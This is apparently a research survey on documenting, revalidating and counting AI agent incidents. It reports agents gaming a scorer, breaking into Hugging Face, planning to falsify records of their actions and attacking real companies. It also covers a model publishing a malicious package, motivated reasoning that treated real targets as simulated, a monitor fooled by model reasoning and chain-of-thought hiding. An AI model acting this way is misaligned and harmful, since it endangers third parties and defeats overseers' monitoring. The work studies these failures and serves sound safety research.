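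Two of the three parties favour the first explanation, but they may not have reached it independently. Hugging Face didn't know whose model had attacked it until OpenAI came forward, so its view of the motive may have been influenced by OpenAI's. The outside investigators hadn't seen OpenAI's report when they published theirs on the same day, so they couldn't respond to it. In a companion post, OpenAI called its understanding of the contributing factors "evolving".

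The case for the scorer explanation starts with the design of the test, which required each agent to exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve a flag, a piece of data that proved success. Within hours of setting up their message board, agents worked out how to calculate the flags without exploiting anything. But they believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had not used the intended flaw. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the calculated flags would have passed. Lemieux and Abouzeid quote OpenAI's description of this as "a failed metagame".

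An agent that already has the right flag doesn't need to steal it. Many of the agents were also convinced that their tasks were impossible, and if they were right, there was no solution to find. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one of the other 700.

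This doesn't rule out the other explanation, because an agent that expected the scorer to check its method could have used a genuine solution, if one existed, to pass. OpenAI reports that on 8 July agents were asking one another for public material about its evaluation exercises on Hugging Face. That request would make sense under either explanation.

Some observations could separate the two:

| Observation | If the agents wanted solutions | If they wanted to understand the scorer | Evidence so far |
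|---|---|---|---|
| What they opened first | Benchmark answers | Scoring code and records of other runs | They took private benchmark data and four code repositories, which could fit either |
| Whether agents with a correct flag joined | Less often than others | About as often as others | Most agents already had one, according to Lemieux and Abouzeid's summary of OpenAI's account |
| What happened when they learned nothing about the scorer | They kept searching for solutions | They lost interest | Activity fell on 12 July, but many agents' runs ended at about the same time |

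Hugging Face's logs could help with the first row independently of OpenAI, if they show the order in which the intruders opened files. A controlled experiment would be better, with researchers putting solutions in one simulated repository and scoring code in another to see which the agents open first. But OpenAI stopped running the unreleased model on 25 July and put its files in restricted storage. GPT-5.6 Sol would be an imperfect substitute, since it accounted for only about 5 per cent of the agents involved.

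The attack may also have had no single motive. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, which passed some on. In a random sample of 30 agents, Wijk and colleagues found nine that had received work originating from that agent. They also found that agents joined the attack because they thought it would help the group's research and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. The purpose of the attack and an individual agent's reason for joining should therefore be separate claims.

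The answer affects what developers should do. If agents were looking for solutions, developers could keep solutions off any platform agents might reach. If they were trying to satisfy a check that did not exist, removing impossible tasks and telling agents how the scoring works would probably help more.

### What a model's written reasoning can show

The scorer explanation relies heavily on the agents' chains of thought, the text that a model writes while deciding what to do. A complete transcript is good evidence that a model wrote certain words before it acted, but weaker evidence that those words explain the action, because a model can write a plausible reason that had no effect on its choice. Lemieux and Abouzeid therefore treat these texts as accounts rather than reports of motive. When they write that an agent "believed" something, they mean only that its written reasoning contained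 the belief.

Ng and colleagues similarly distinguish hard evidence from soft evidence. Hard evidence is something a fixed procedure can check without trusting the model, such as a comparison of two copies of a database. Soft evidence, in which they include chains of thought, depends on the truth of what the model wrote. The distinction works well for claims about what an agent did. It is less helpful for claims about motive, because comparing databases can show that records vanished but not why the agent deleted them.

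One way to test a model's stated reason is to change the facts it depends on. AISI did this in its simulation of Mythos 5's attack on an open-source project. The model carried on despite clarifications that the maintainer was real, so its claim that he was simulated seems to have had little influence. Lemieux and Abouzeid describe a contrasting result from Anthropic, whose model Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised a real company's system but treated being able to reach it as permission to attack. When Anthropic added signs that the attack was unauthorised, the model attacked significantly less often, as one would expect if its belief about permission had mattered.

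Behaviour that puts an agent at a disadvantage can also support its stated reason. Agents on the message board warned newcomers not to look at the calculated flags, in case the scorer disqualified them. Some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that would reveal more about the scorer. Either behaviour is hard to explain unless the agents' beliefs about the scorer were guiding them.

What agents wrote about ethics was a poor guide to what they did. Some wrote that the attack was unethical and refused to take part, while others recognised that it was outside their task and joined anyway. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 per cent soon took part.

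Training can make written reasoning less reliable. Lemieux and Abouzeid cite an experiment in which penalising models for "bad thoughts" taught them to hide their intentions while continuing to misbehave. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought. This is a reason to give its agents' reasoning more weight. The agents also showed little interest in disguising their reasoning, even while working out how to falsify the record of their actions.

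A model's answers to questions after an incident are a different kind of evidence. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers. Anthropic also changed its explanation of its incidents after deciding that its models' reasoning was biased towards treating the targets as simulated.

Readers of the investigation also see only a small part of the agents' reasoning. Wijk and colleagues included more than 100 verbatim passages in their private report to OpenAI, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so they paraphrased some of the others. A record that cites an agent's reasoning should note whether the wording is the agent's own, since a paraphrase adds someone else's interpretation.

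### What to store about a dispute

AIID editors can also use hedged titles to attribute a disputed judgement. When people disagree about whether a video is AI-generated, Atherton and McGregor recommend wording such as "Video Reportedly Identified as AI-Generated". They also tell editors to leave speculative motives out of descriptions. An AIID entry on the Hugging Face intrusion could therefore avoid taking a side on why it happened, but its description wouldn't help a reader compare the explanations.

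When AI involvement is disputed, editors can add a short note saying who attributed the incident to AI. These notes are optional, and because they are free text, it is hard to search for every case with a disputed cause. If later reporting undermines a central claim, editors pause work on the entry or revise it. If nothing supports AI involvement any longer, they may reclassify or remove the entry. This keeps doubtful cases out of the archive, but anyone who had cited a removed entry would also need to know what had changed.

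An evidence record can keep the dispute attached to the exact claim it concerns. An entry for the Kiro case might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim in dispute | Kiro caused the Cost Explorer disruption |
| First position | Press reports: engineers let Kiro try to delete and recreate the environment |
| Evidence for it | Journalists' accounts of what happened inside Amazon |
| Second position | Amazon: misconfigured access controls caused it, and AI did not |
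| Evidence for it | The company's statement |
| Date of both positions | February 2026 |
| What would settle it | Kiro's command log, the access settings at the time, and a record of who approved the deletion |
| Who probably has that evidence | Amazon |

The date matters because a party may change its position or publish its evidence later. Readers can use the last two fields to judge whether a dispute is likely to be resolved. Amazon could probably settle much of this one by publishing its logs, but no document could show for certain what Adam Raine would have done without ChatGPT. In such a case, the recorder should write in the field that no known evidence would settle the dispute, so that readers don't expect further investigation to resolve it.

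Listing two positions side by side can make them look equally strong. The evidence fields partly correct this by showing when one party has published logs and the other has only made a statement. If new evidence settles the dispute, the editor should remove the contested grade but keep both positions and their dates.

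## Revalidation and superseded findings

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations during cybersecurity tests. By 9 September Anthropic had gone back to its own records, raised the number to four and changed its explanation, although no further break-in had taken place.

Revalidation means checking a finding again. An investigator can re-read the original evidence, rerun the scenario or put a different model in the same position.

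| What the investigator does | What it can overturn | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Re-reads the original evidence | Any claim about the event: whether it occurred, who acted, what harm followed and why | Whatever the records never captured |
| Reruns the scenario | A claim about cause, or a claim that such behaviour couldn't happen | Whether the same cause was at work in the original event |
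| Tests another model | A claim about models in general, or about how current models behave | What the original model did |

### Re-reading the evidence

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six test runs in which a model had to find hidden data on a fictional target. In four of them, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared the target's name. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems installed it. An unreleased research model broke into one company's application, then recognised that the company was real and stopped.

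Anthropic judged these events "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software that runs a test). Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, so they believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulations.

The explanation changed in two steps. On 31 August, Anthropic blamed an operational security failure and two alignment issues: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 9 September, set out the evidence for the alignment issues.

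Anthropic's July search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed another set with internet access, which contained the fourth incident. Staff found that set almost by accident in August, while assembling transcripts for METR to review. In the incident, which dated from January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. The model tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so didn't work. It then got into a stranger's machine and read one person's personal information. It also tried to give up seven more times.

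Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. This is much stronger evidence for a count of four than the July search was for a count of three, although a Claude model did most of the reading.

| Claim | July | September | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of incidents | Three, in six runs | Four, in seven runs | Superseded |
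| Earliest incident | April 2026 | January 2026 | Superseded |
| Claude models carried out the attacks | Yes | Yes | Stood |
| A configuration error left internet access open | Yes | Yes | Stood |
| The models reasonably took real systems for simulated ones | Arguably | No: their reasoning was biased | Superseded |
| The research model stopped after recognising a real company | Yes | Yes, but it rarely did so in replays | Stood, now qualified |

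The attribution claim stood because it is based on transcripts of what the models did. The claim about what the models reasonably believed was based on what they wrote about their situation, and Anthropic now regrets relying on that alone.

To test this, researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of output, without any context, that the model had received during its attack. The copies judged 79 per cent of the output to be evidence of a real system. During the attack, Mythos 5 had clearly identified such evidence in only about 1 per cent of its actions.

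The instruction that there was no internet access may explain some of that gap, because the copies hadn't read it, and a model that has read it has some reason to interpret ambiguous signs as part of a simulation. The results of a second experiment are harder to explain this way. Researchers added signs that the internet was real just as Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it still went ahead in roughly 45 per cent of replays, about as often as before. Only an outright statement that it was on the public internet reliably stopped it from uploading the package by its original route.

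The replays also undercut Anthropic's suggestion in July that more advanced models might respond more appropriately, which it made after noting that the newest of its three models was the one that stopped. When researchers replayed that model from the moment it recognised the company, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of replays, so its stopping in the original run may have been luck.

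One of Anthropic's automated monitors made much the same mistake as the company's July report. The monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, but about 50 per cent when researchers removed the reasoning. Anyone who re-reads a transcript should probably judge the actions before reading the model's explanation.

So far, most of the corrections have come from Anthropic itself. It has published the Mythos 5 transcript, which outsiders can check, and signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of all four incidents. The first term was eight weeks, with an option to extend. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR staff received access to Anthropic's systems in October, with the right to publish on incidents without prior approval, subject to limited redactions.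 METR's 5 November report on Anthropic covers the use of AI in the company's own research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this report is separate from the investigation of the hacking incidents. Until METR publishes its findings on those incidents, the revised explanation is uncorroborated, as the original one was.

In AISI's study of a different attack by Mythos 5, Järviniemi and colleagues used AISI's own transcripts and listed 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave for treating a real person as simulated. They found no clearly invalid arguments for treating the person as real. Mythos 5 cited the year 2026 as a sign of a simulation, as it had in Anthropic's incident, although Anthropic released the model in 2026. These results support the claim that Mythos 5 tends to reason this way, but they can't corroborate an account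 of what happened in Anthropic's tests. The two organisations also shared findings while they worked.

### Rerunning the scenario

Slocum, Palan and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI-HuggingFace*, rebuilt the July intrusion into Hugging Face from public information. They divided it into four steps, following a presentation by OpenAI, and built a separate environment for each. They ran the tested models 64 times in each environment. Claude Opus 4.8 judged the results, and the researchers also read many of the transcripts.

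| Step in the original incident | Situation in the rerun | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agents wrote files to shared infrastructure without permission | The agent must fill in a spreadsheet from online files but has no internet access | GLM 5.2 left test files in 7 of 64 runs |
| Agents asked one another for help | A data file is missing, and notes from simulated agents keep appearing | Hard to produce in any model |
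| Agents shared working methods | A security challenge is impossible, and other agents' notes ask for internet access | Varied greatly between models |
| Agents used a shared method to reach outside systems | A challenge file is missing, and a note mentions solutions on Hugging Face | Very frequent |

GLM 5.2 and its successor GLM 5.3 are openly available models. In the third step, GLM 5.2 reasoned about the other agents 2 per cent of the time, whereas GLM 5.3 did so 92 per cent of the time and often then shared what it had found. Such a large difference between two versions of one model suggests caution about results from any substitute for OpenAI's agents.

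Slocum and colleagues did not have access to OpenAI's unreleased model, which did most of the original work, and they could not use GPT-5.6 Sol in the last two steps because of its safeguards. Their environments were also simpler than OpenAI's, and each run had one real agent surrounded by simulated ones. They think their version of the second step is the least faithful, because the result depended heavily on the notes they had planted. Requests for help also became much more common when they added one line to the instructions telling the agent it had been trained to collaborate.

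The study therefore reproduced the four behaviours separately, not the chain in which hundreds of agents built on one another's work. If each behaviour is common on its own, the chain becomes more plausible, but the original chain may also have depended on the number of agents and how long they ran.

Slocum and colleagues then had an AI system invent its own scenarios from a general description of each behaviour. The search eventually produced all four behaviours, though asking for help took far more attempts than the other three. A search like this shows that a behaviour is possible but gives little information about how common it is. A behaviour that occurs in 1 per cent of attempts has an 80 per cent chance of appearing at least once in 161 attempts (1 − 0.99¹⁶¹ ≈ 0.8).

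Anthropic rebuilt a simplified version of the same attack and got the opposite result. None of eight production models attacked the simulated Hugging Face. A variant of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in scoring did so in 38 per cent of runs. The two studies used different models and set-ups, so they don't contradict each other. But a reader who saw only the results for Anthropic's production models might wrongly conclude that the behaviour was unique to OpenAI's models.

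Neither study was designed to isolate a single cause of the original attack. That requires a matched control, a copy of the scenario that differs only in the suspected cause. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* presents a system called ROGUE-AI that builds such pairs from incident reports. For each report it identifies the hazard that the report blames, then creates one environment with the hazard and one without. The effect of the hazard on a given model is

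Pr(harm | hazard present) − Pr(harm | hazard removed).

One example is the case of Replit's coding agent, which deleted a live database in 2025. The report attributes the deletion to the agent's development work sharing a database with the live website. In the rebuilt version, the agent has to fix a bug, and the software's tests run on the live database, or on a temporary one in the control. Current models wiped the live data in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions.

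Across 108 such replications of 96 incidents, the researchers reproduced the reported harm in 89 per cent. Agents built on five current models made the reported mistake in 18 to 33 per cent of runs, depending on the model, and in at most 1 per cent of control runs. To check the building process, some replications were built a second time without sight of the first version. Harm occurred in 11 of 30 sessions with the second versions and 11 of 33 with the originals.

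The design all but guarantees the low rate in the controls, because a replication passes its checks only if even a deliberately reckless agent causes no harm in the control. For example, an agent that runs the tests on a temporary database can't lose live data by doing so, however careless it is. The 18 to 33 per cent figure is more informative, because it measures how often current models fail to notice the hazard when it is there.

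In 62 of the 72 incidents with real-world harm, no attacker was involved and the agent missed an ordinary hazard while doing its assigned task. A warning that named the hazard and its consequence reduced harm in all five models, whereas an unrelated note of the same length left most of the harm in place.

### From "can" to "did"

A successful rerun shows that certain conditions can produce a behaviour, but not that they did so in the original event, because other conditions might also have produced it.

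Suppose an agent has deleted a database, and investigators know that either the tests shared the live database or someone had written a misleading instruction, but not both. They think the two are equally likely. They rerun the task with a shared database, and the agent deletes the data in 30 per cent of runs.

If a misleading instruction would also lead to deletion in 30 per cent of runs, the odds between the two explanations are still even. If the figure is only 3 per cent, the odds are ten to one in favour of the shared database, a probability of about 0.91. The investigators can't tell which case applies until they test the instruction as well. Even then, they need the original logs to establish which conditions were present.

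This limits what a rerun can add to a grade. ROGUE-AI's result supports the claim that a shared database can lead current agents to destroy live data. It makes the published explanation of the Replit case more plausible, but it isn't a second source for what Replit's agent did.

A failed rerun is also weak evidence against the original report. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* calculates that if no harm occurs in 15 sessions, the true rate could still be as high as about 20 per cent, and if none occurs in 30, as high as about 11 per cent. A behaviour that occurs once in a thousand runs would probably not appear in either test, but it would occur about a thousand times if a company ran the agent a million times.

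### Testing other models

Anthropic and AISI followed up the summer's incidents by putting newer models in similar situations. In a simulated internet, Anthropic gave its models a security challenge they could solve only by going outside the permitted scope. Across 150 runs, it counted how often a model took at least one severely harmful action, such as inventing an identity, deceiving someone or breaking into a third party's system.

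AISI first tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model. For *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 scenarios in which earlier attempts at a security challenge had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. They switched off the safeguards that would normally block such attacks. Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside software project in 29 per cent of runs, compared with 6 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.5 never did so, but it was tested on fewer scenarios.

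In November Järviniemi and colleagues reported results on the same scenarios for eight models, including Mythos 5.

| Model | Anthropic's test: at least one severely harmful action (per cent of runs) | AISI's test: tried to deliver malicious code (per cent of runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82 | 60 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31 | 1 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33 | 0.3 |
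| Claude Opus 5.5 | No result | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | No result | 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No result | 7 |
| GPT-5.5 | No result | 0 |

AISI's two figures for Astra, 29 and 32 per cent, are close enough that the difference could be due to chance. A record should keep both with their dates, because the second doesn't correct the first.

Both tests put Mythos 5 well ahead of the other Claude models, but their results differ widely for its successors. Mythos 5.1 behaved badly in a third of Anthropic's runs and in about one in 300 of AISI's. Part of the difference is that inventing an identity is enough to count as severely harmful in Anthropic's test, whereas AISI's column counts only the last stage of an attack. Anthropic also used an AI auditor that tried to provoke bad behaviour, and warns that its rates are probably higher than a fixed environment would produce. Both results are therefore qualified,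 and neither is an estimate of what customers will see.

The choice of comparison also affects how large the improvement seems. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did far better than Mythos 5 in Anthropic's test, but worse than the older Opus 4.6 and 4.7, at 21 and 22 per cent. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the worst of its production models across all its replications, but in its chart for a related test of whether models try to get out of a restricted environment, Sonnet 4.6 scored higher, at 70 per cent against 59 for Mythos 5.

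A more basic problem is that the models may have realised the situation was artificial, which could distort the results in either direction. A model that thinks nothing is real may do things it would otherwise avoid, and Astra stated in 89 per cent of runs that the responses to its actions were fabricated. A model that suspects its alignment is being tested may behave better than usual. Mythos 5 raised that suspicion in only 2 per cent of runs, while the newer Claude models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the newer models are better aligned or just better at recognising the test.

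Some comparisons within a single model are easier to interpret. Souly and colleagues chose ten scenarios because Astra often misbehaved in them, then added a sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Unsanctioned actions fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. Astra's awareness of the simulation was presumably similar in both conditions, so the clearer instruction probably explains most of the fall.

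Järviniemi and colleagues also placed ten models at the point just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code in July. In 42 per cent of all runs, the model continued the attack or prepared to. This is strong evidence that the July incident didn't reflect a quirk of one model. However, each model started with a plan that Mythos 5 had already made, so the figure doesn't measure how often the others would have come up with it themselves.

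### What a better successor changes

If a developer replaces a model that misbehaved with one that doesn't, the developer might argue that the old finding is out of date and that a public record should mark it as superseded.

Whether the developer is right depends on the wording of the claim. A better successor would make it false to say that "Anthropic's most capable public model takes severely harmful actions in about 80 per cent of these runs", because that claim is about the current model. A test of Mythos 5.1 has no bearing on the claim that "Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82 per cent of 150 runs in September 2026", which reports a past result. Only a problem with the original test, such as an error in how Anthropic classified the runs, could supersede that claim.

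The developer can fairly complain if readers assume an old result describes its current product. The remedy is for the claim to name the model and date and link to results for later models. Someone choosing a product can then follow the link, and someone studying what happened in 2026 can still use the original.

The historical finding also remains useful after the model is gone, as the baseline for any claim of improvement. Newer models don't always improve. OpenAI's models did progressively worse on AISI's test, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra. Discarding each model's result when its successor was released would have hidden this trend.

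Re-examining old failures can also help explain them. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. One had practised on tasks it couldn't legitimately complete and was rewarded only for accepting failure. Anthropic released the other, which employees found more usable and which had scored only slightly worse on alignment tests. After the incidents, researchers gave a half-trained copy of Mythos 5 a wider range of these tasks. Its median score was 2 on a ten-point scale where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, compared with 4 for the released model. Anthropic now thinks leaving the tasks out was a mistake.

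### Rules for a record that keeps its history

A record needs a permanent identifier for each incident and for each claim about it. AISI labelled its July incident INC-2026-07-28-01, and Järviniemi and colleagues could cite that label in November without confusion. Anthropic had no permanent labels. In July it called the Opus 4.7 case Incident 1 and the Mythos 5 case Incident 2. In September it called the Mythos 5 case Incident A and the Opus 4.7 case Incident B, but one passage still refers to "incident 3". A reader who sees "Anthropic's first incident" in a later paper can't be sure which one the writer means.

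Editors should never reuse an identifier, even after merging two entries or withdrawing one. The old identifier should lead to a short note explaining the change.

Each version of a claim also needs a date, because a page can change while its address stays the same. On 10 September Anthropic corrected two details in the assessment it had published the day before. PyPI removed the malicious package in less than an hour, rather than about 90 minutes, and the research model got into one neighbouring system, rather than several. Anthropic's note gives both the old and new wording, which is good practice.

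In both cases, the July report was closer to the truth. According to that report, the package was online for roughly an hour and one company was compromised. Always adopting the latest version would have replaced both claims with less accurate ones for a day. An editor should mark a claim as superseded only when there is reason to think the new version is better.

The record should list the date of the event separately from the date of each finding about it. The January incident entered the public record in September. With both dates, a reader can work out what was publicly known on, say, 15 August, which matters when judging a decision made then.

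When a new report corrects an old one, each has to link to the other. The new report usually cites the old one, as Anthropic's September assessment did. But readers who find the old report first need the correction most, and they can't follow a link that exists only in the new one.

A change to one claim should prompt a check of everything that repeats or depends on it. The correction to Anthropic's page, for example, missed a timeline that still describes the research model as breaking into "neighboring hosts", in the plural.

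### Why corrections fail to travel

Science has much more experience with this problem. When a journal retracts a paper, it publishes a notice and usually marks the article, yet other researchers often keep citing it without mentioning the retraction. *Continued use of retracted papers* (Hsiao and Schneider, 2021) examined 13,252 passages in biomedical articles that cited a paper after its retraction. Only 722 of them, or 5.4 per cent, acknowledged the retraction.

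In 2008, a journal retracted a report of a clinical trial of a nutritional supplement because of falsified data. In a case study of the paper, Schneider and colleagues (2020) could examine the wording of 112 later citations, and 107 of these didn't mention the retraction. They also found problems in how digital libraries displayed the paper's status.

Someone who saved a copy of a paper before it was retracted, or who took the reference from another article, may never see the retraction notice. The same thing can easily happen with incidents. A newspaper story from July that mentions three break-ins will stay online, and the people who maintain a database that copied the number may have no reason to check it again. The OECD's monitor can even file a late correction as a new event.

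Specialists may be more likely to use updated findings. Lemieux and Abouzeid, writing after the September assessment, count four Anthropic incidents and describe the company's revised explanation, but they were studying these incidents in detail. A policy paper that needs one sentence on the subject is more likely to repeat what an earlier paper said.

A journal retraction usually withdraws a whole paper, whereas a finding about an incident often changes in one respect and holds in others. A "retracted" stamp on Anthropic's July report would also have cast doubt on the attribution, which still held. Databases that import entries from one another should therefore copy each claim's identifier and version date so that their software can regularly check whether the original has changed.

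## How selective disclosure biases incident counts

Even if every claim in a database were corrected, its incident count could still be misleading, because the database holds only the incidents that reached it. An incident's *inclusion probability* is the chance that it appears in a given public record. If that chance were the same for every incident, a count would at least show which kinds are most common and whether they are becoming more common. In practice, it varies widely between kinds of incident, between companies and over time.

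### Six filters

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six filters that an incident must pass to appear in a public database. One of its examples of an incident that would probably fail is a credit-scoring model that penalises residents of certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. The right-hand column of the table gives an invented reason that this case might fail each filter.

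| Filter | What has to happen | How the credit-scoring case could drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The harm occurs and someone can notice it | Each applicant sees only their own refusal |
| Attribution | Someone recognises it as a failure of AI | Applicants blame their own finances |
| Recording | Someone makes a record, and it survives | The lender replaces the model and deletes the old scores |
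| Disclosure | The record reaches someone who reports it | The lender's auditors have signed a confidentiality agreement |
| Capture | The database picks up the report | The only article is in a language that no contributor reads |
| Scope | The report fits the database's definition | The article describes a general pattern rather than an event |

A chatbot's shocking answer to an American user has a much better chance of being recorded as an incident. The user posts a screenshot, the post goes viral and the company apologises. Mengesha and colleagues also rate a fatal self-driving car crash as very likely to be recorded, because a regulator will investigate it. Cases of algorithmic bias that people pursue through the courts have an intermediate chance.

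Which incidents a database captures can depend on relatively few people. When Mengesha and colleagues examined AIID, it had received 5,866 submissions, and 123 named contributors had sent 4,932 of them. Most contributors seem to come across an article in their ordinary reading and forward it, so their reading habits affect what the database contains.

The biases at the different stages multiply. For one kind of incident, the expected number of entries is

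E(entries) = N × p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆

where N is the number of incidents that occurred and each p is the share that passes one filter, among those that passed all the earlier ones. For example, p₂ is the share of detected incidents that someone attributes to AI. The product of the six shares is the inclusion probability. The formula assumes that each incident produces at most one entry and that no entry is false, so duplicates and mistaken reports would add to the count.

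Even small losses compound over six stages. If 80 per cent of incidents pass each stage, only about 26 per cent reach the database (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26).

Suppose 1,000 biased credit decisions occur in a year, each with a 2 per cent chance of entering the database, and 200 shocking chatbot answers occur, each with a 25 per cent chance. The database would then contain about 20 credit decisions and 50 chatbot answers. A reader would conclude that the chatbot answers were two and a half times as common as the credit decisions, when they were a fifth as common.

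### Trends without any change in incidents

Over time, the number of entries changes in proportion to both the number of incidents and the probability that an incident is included. If the number of biased credit decisions stays at 1,000 a year but growing newspaper interest raises the inclusion probability from 2 to 6 per cent, the number of entries triples from 20 to 60 a year.

Mengesha and colleagues tried to count conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm by US users or failed to discourage it. They had a language model read AIID's entries and estimate how many such conversations each one described. The estimates totaled two for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Two entries account for almost all of the increase. One is based on a statement by OpenAI about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and the other on an assessment of chatbot personas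 that seemed designed to promote various harms.

Such conversations surely took place in 2024 too, but nobody had published a number for them. Using OpenAI's percentages and figures on chatbot use, Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the true total rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million, a factor of 1.7. The estimate is weakened by its assumption that other companies' chatbots and users resemble OpenAI's, but it still suggests that most of the rise in the database came from disclosure.

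### The Agent Incident Registry

How an incident becomes public can also determine how harmful the incidents in a collection appear. The clearest evidence comes from the Agent Incident Registry, because Kumar and colleagues recorded how each case surfaced.

*Grading Reported AI Incidents* is based on a search of 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, academic demonstrations, court records and the press. The search produced 602 candidates, and merging 115 duplicates left 487 records, covering disclosures from 2022 to 5 September 2026. Every record needs a retrieved source and a supporting quotation, and another 52 leads that didn't meet this requirement were set aside. A case also has to involve something specific to agents, such as tool use or authority delegated by a user. This excludes deepfakes, disputes over training data and most tricks that only get a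 chatbot to write forbidden text.

A single record can cover one deleted database or a whole malware campaign, so the number of records is a poor measure of the number of victims.

| How the case became public | Records | With realised harm | Share (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the wild: someone observed a real attack or attempt | 110 | 92 | 84 |
| Safety failure: the system went wrong without an attacker | 92 | 87 | 95 |
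| Responsible disclosure: someone reported a flaw in a released product | 199 | 2 | 1 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 | 3 |
| All | 487 | 184 | 38 |

The overall figure of 38 per cent mostly reflects how many records came from each route. Researchers who find a flaw usually publish it before it hurts anyone, while a safety failure tends to attract attention because of the damage it causes. If researchers had published fewer flaws, the overall figure would have been higher, even if agents had behaved the same way.

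For claims about what agents do, Kumar and colleagues use only the 336 records in which a generative system itself took the action. The other records include self-driving cars, attacks on AI systems and cases where a person acted on an AI's output. Of the 336, 81 (24 per cent) involved realised harm.

The share of records involving realised harm depends heavily on a few prolific publishers. The largest source, an independent research site called Embrace The Red, supplied 75 records, none of which involved realised harm. Excluding them raises the share to 81 of 261, or 31 per cent. Excluding the ten largest sources, which supplied just over half of the records, raises it to 67 of 166, or 40 per cent.

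The usual confidence interval for 81 of 336 records is 20 to 29 per cent, but it is calculated as if every record were independent. Kumar and colleagues also resampled whole sources, keeping or dropping all of a source's records together, and got a wider interval of 15 to 38 per cent. Both intervals describe this collection of disclosures and do not estimate the risk of using an agent.

Autonomy may well make agents more dangerous, but the registry's records can't show this, because the mix of disclosure routes differs between levels of autonomy. Among the 336 records, the share with realised harm is 8 per cent for assistants, 24 per cent for semi-autonomous systems and 54 per cent for fully autonomous ones. However, 76 of the 83 assistant records are responsible disclosures or research demonstrations, compared with 26 of the 59 records for fully autonomous systems. When Kumar and colleagues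 adjusted the full catalogue so that every level of autonomy had the same mix of disclosure routes, the shares were 42 per cent for assistants, 34 per cent for semi-autonomous systems and 45 per cent for fully autonomous ones.

Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, which could have influenced what they collected and how they labelled it. They also note that people seldom report safeguards that worked. For example, a company has little reason to tell anyone that a confirmation step stopped its agent from deleting a database.

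### What companies tell investors

The disclosure filter is usually hard to measure because nobody outside a company knows what it has kept quiet. Two studies avoid this problem by starting with incidents that are already public and checking whether the companies involved mentioned them in filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Listed companies must disclose material risks in these filings, meaning risks that a reasonable investor would probably consider important.

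Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, started with 1,389 AIID incidents dated from 2019 to 2026. They could link 307 to 21 US-listed companies. Most of the others involved private companies, organisations that they couldn't identify with confidence, or no named organisation at all. For each of the 307, they searched the company's filings from the following 12 months.

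Four incidents were described specifically, and three more appeared only through a legal consequence, such as a regulator's action. Together they make up seven of 307, or 2.3 per cent (95 per cent interval 0.9 to 4.6). Only three of the seven had appeared within six months, and extending the search to two years added none to the seven.

Money and legal proceedings seem to have influenced disclosure more than the severity of the harm did. The disclosures include losses of about $304 million at the property company Zillow and $478 million at Cruise, the self-driving car company owned by General Motors. The filings covered two of the 42 most severe incidents. But with only seven disclosures, the study could easily have missed an effect of severity.

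*Whose Risks Count?* finds that companies disclosed about half of the 1,901 incidents it covers. The gap between 2 and 50 per cent comes mainly from the rule for what counts as a match.

| | Chincholikar and Chawla | *Whose Risks Count?* |
|---|---|---|
| Source of incidents | AIID | AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor |
| Incidents | 307 | 1,901 |
| What counts as disclosure | A filing identifies the event or its legal consequence | A filing mentions the same type of risk, out of 24 types |
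| Filings searched | Those from the 12 months after the incident | Those in force before it, and the next one after it |
| Result | 7 disclosed (2.3 per cent) | 944 disclosed (49.7 per cent) |

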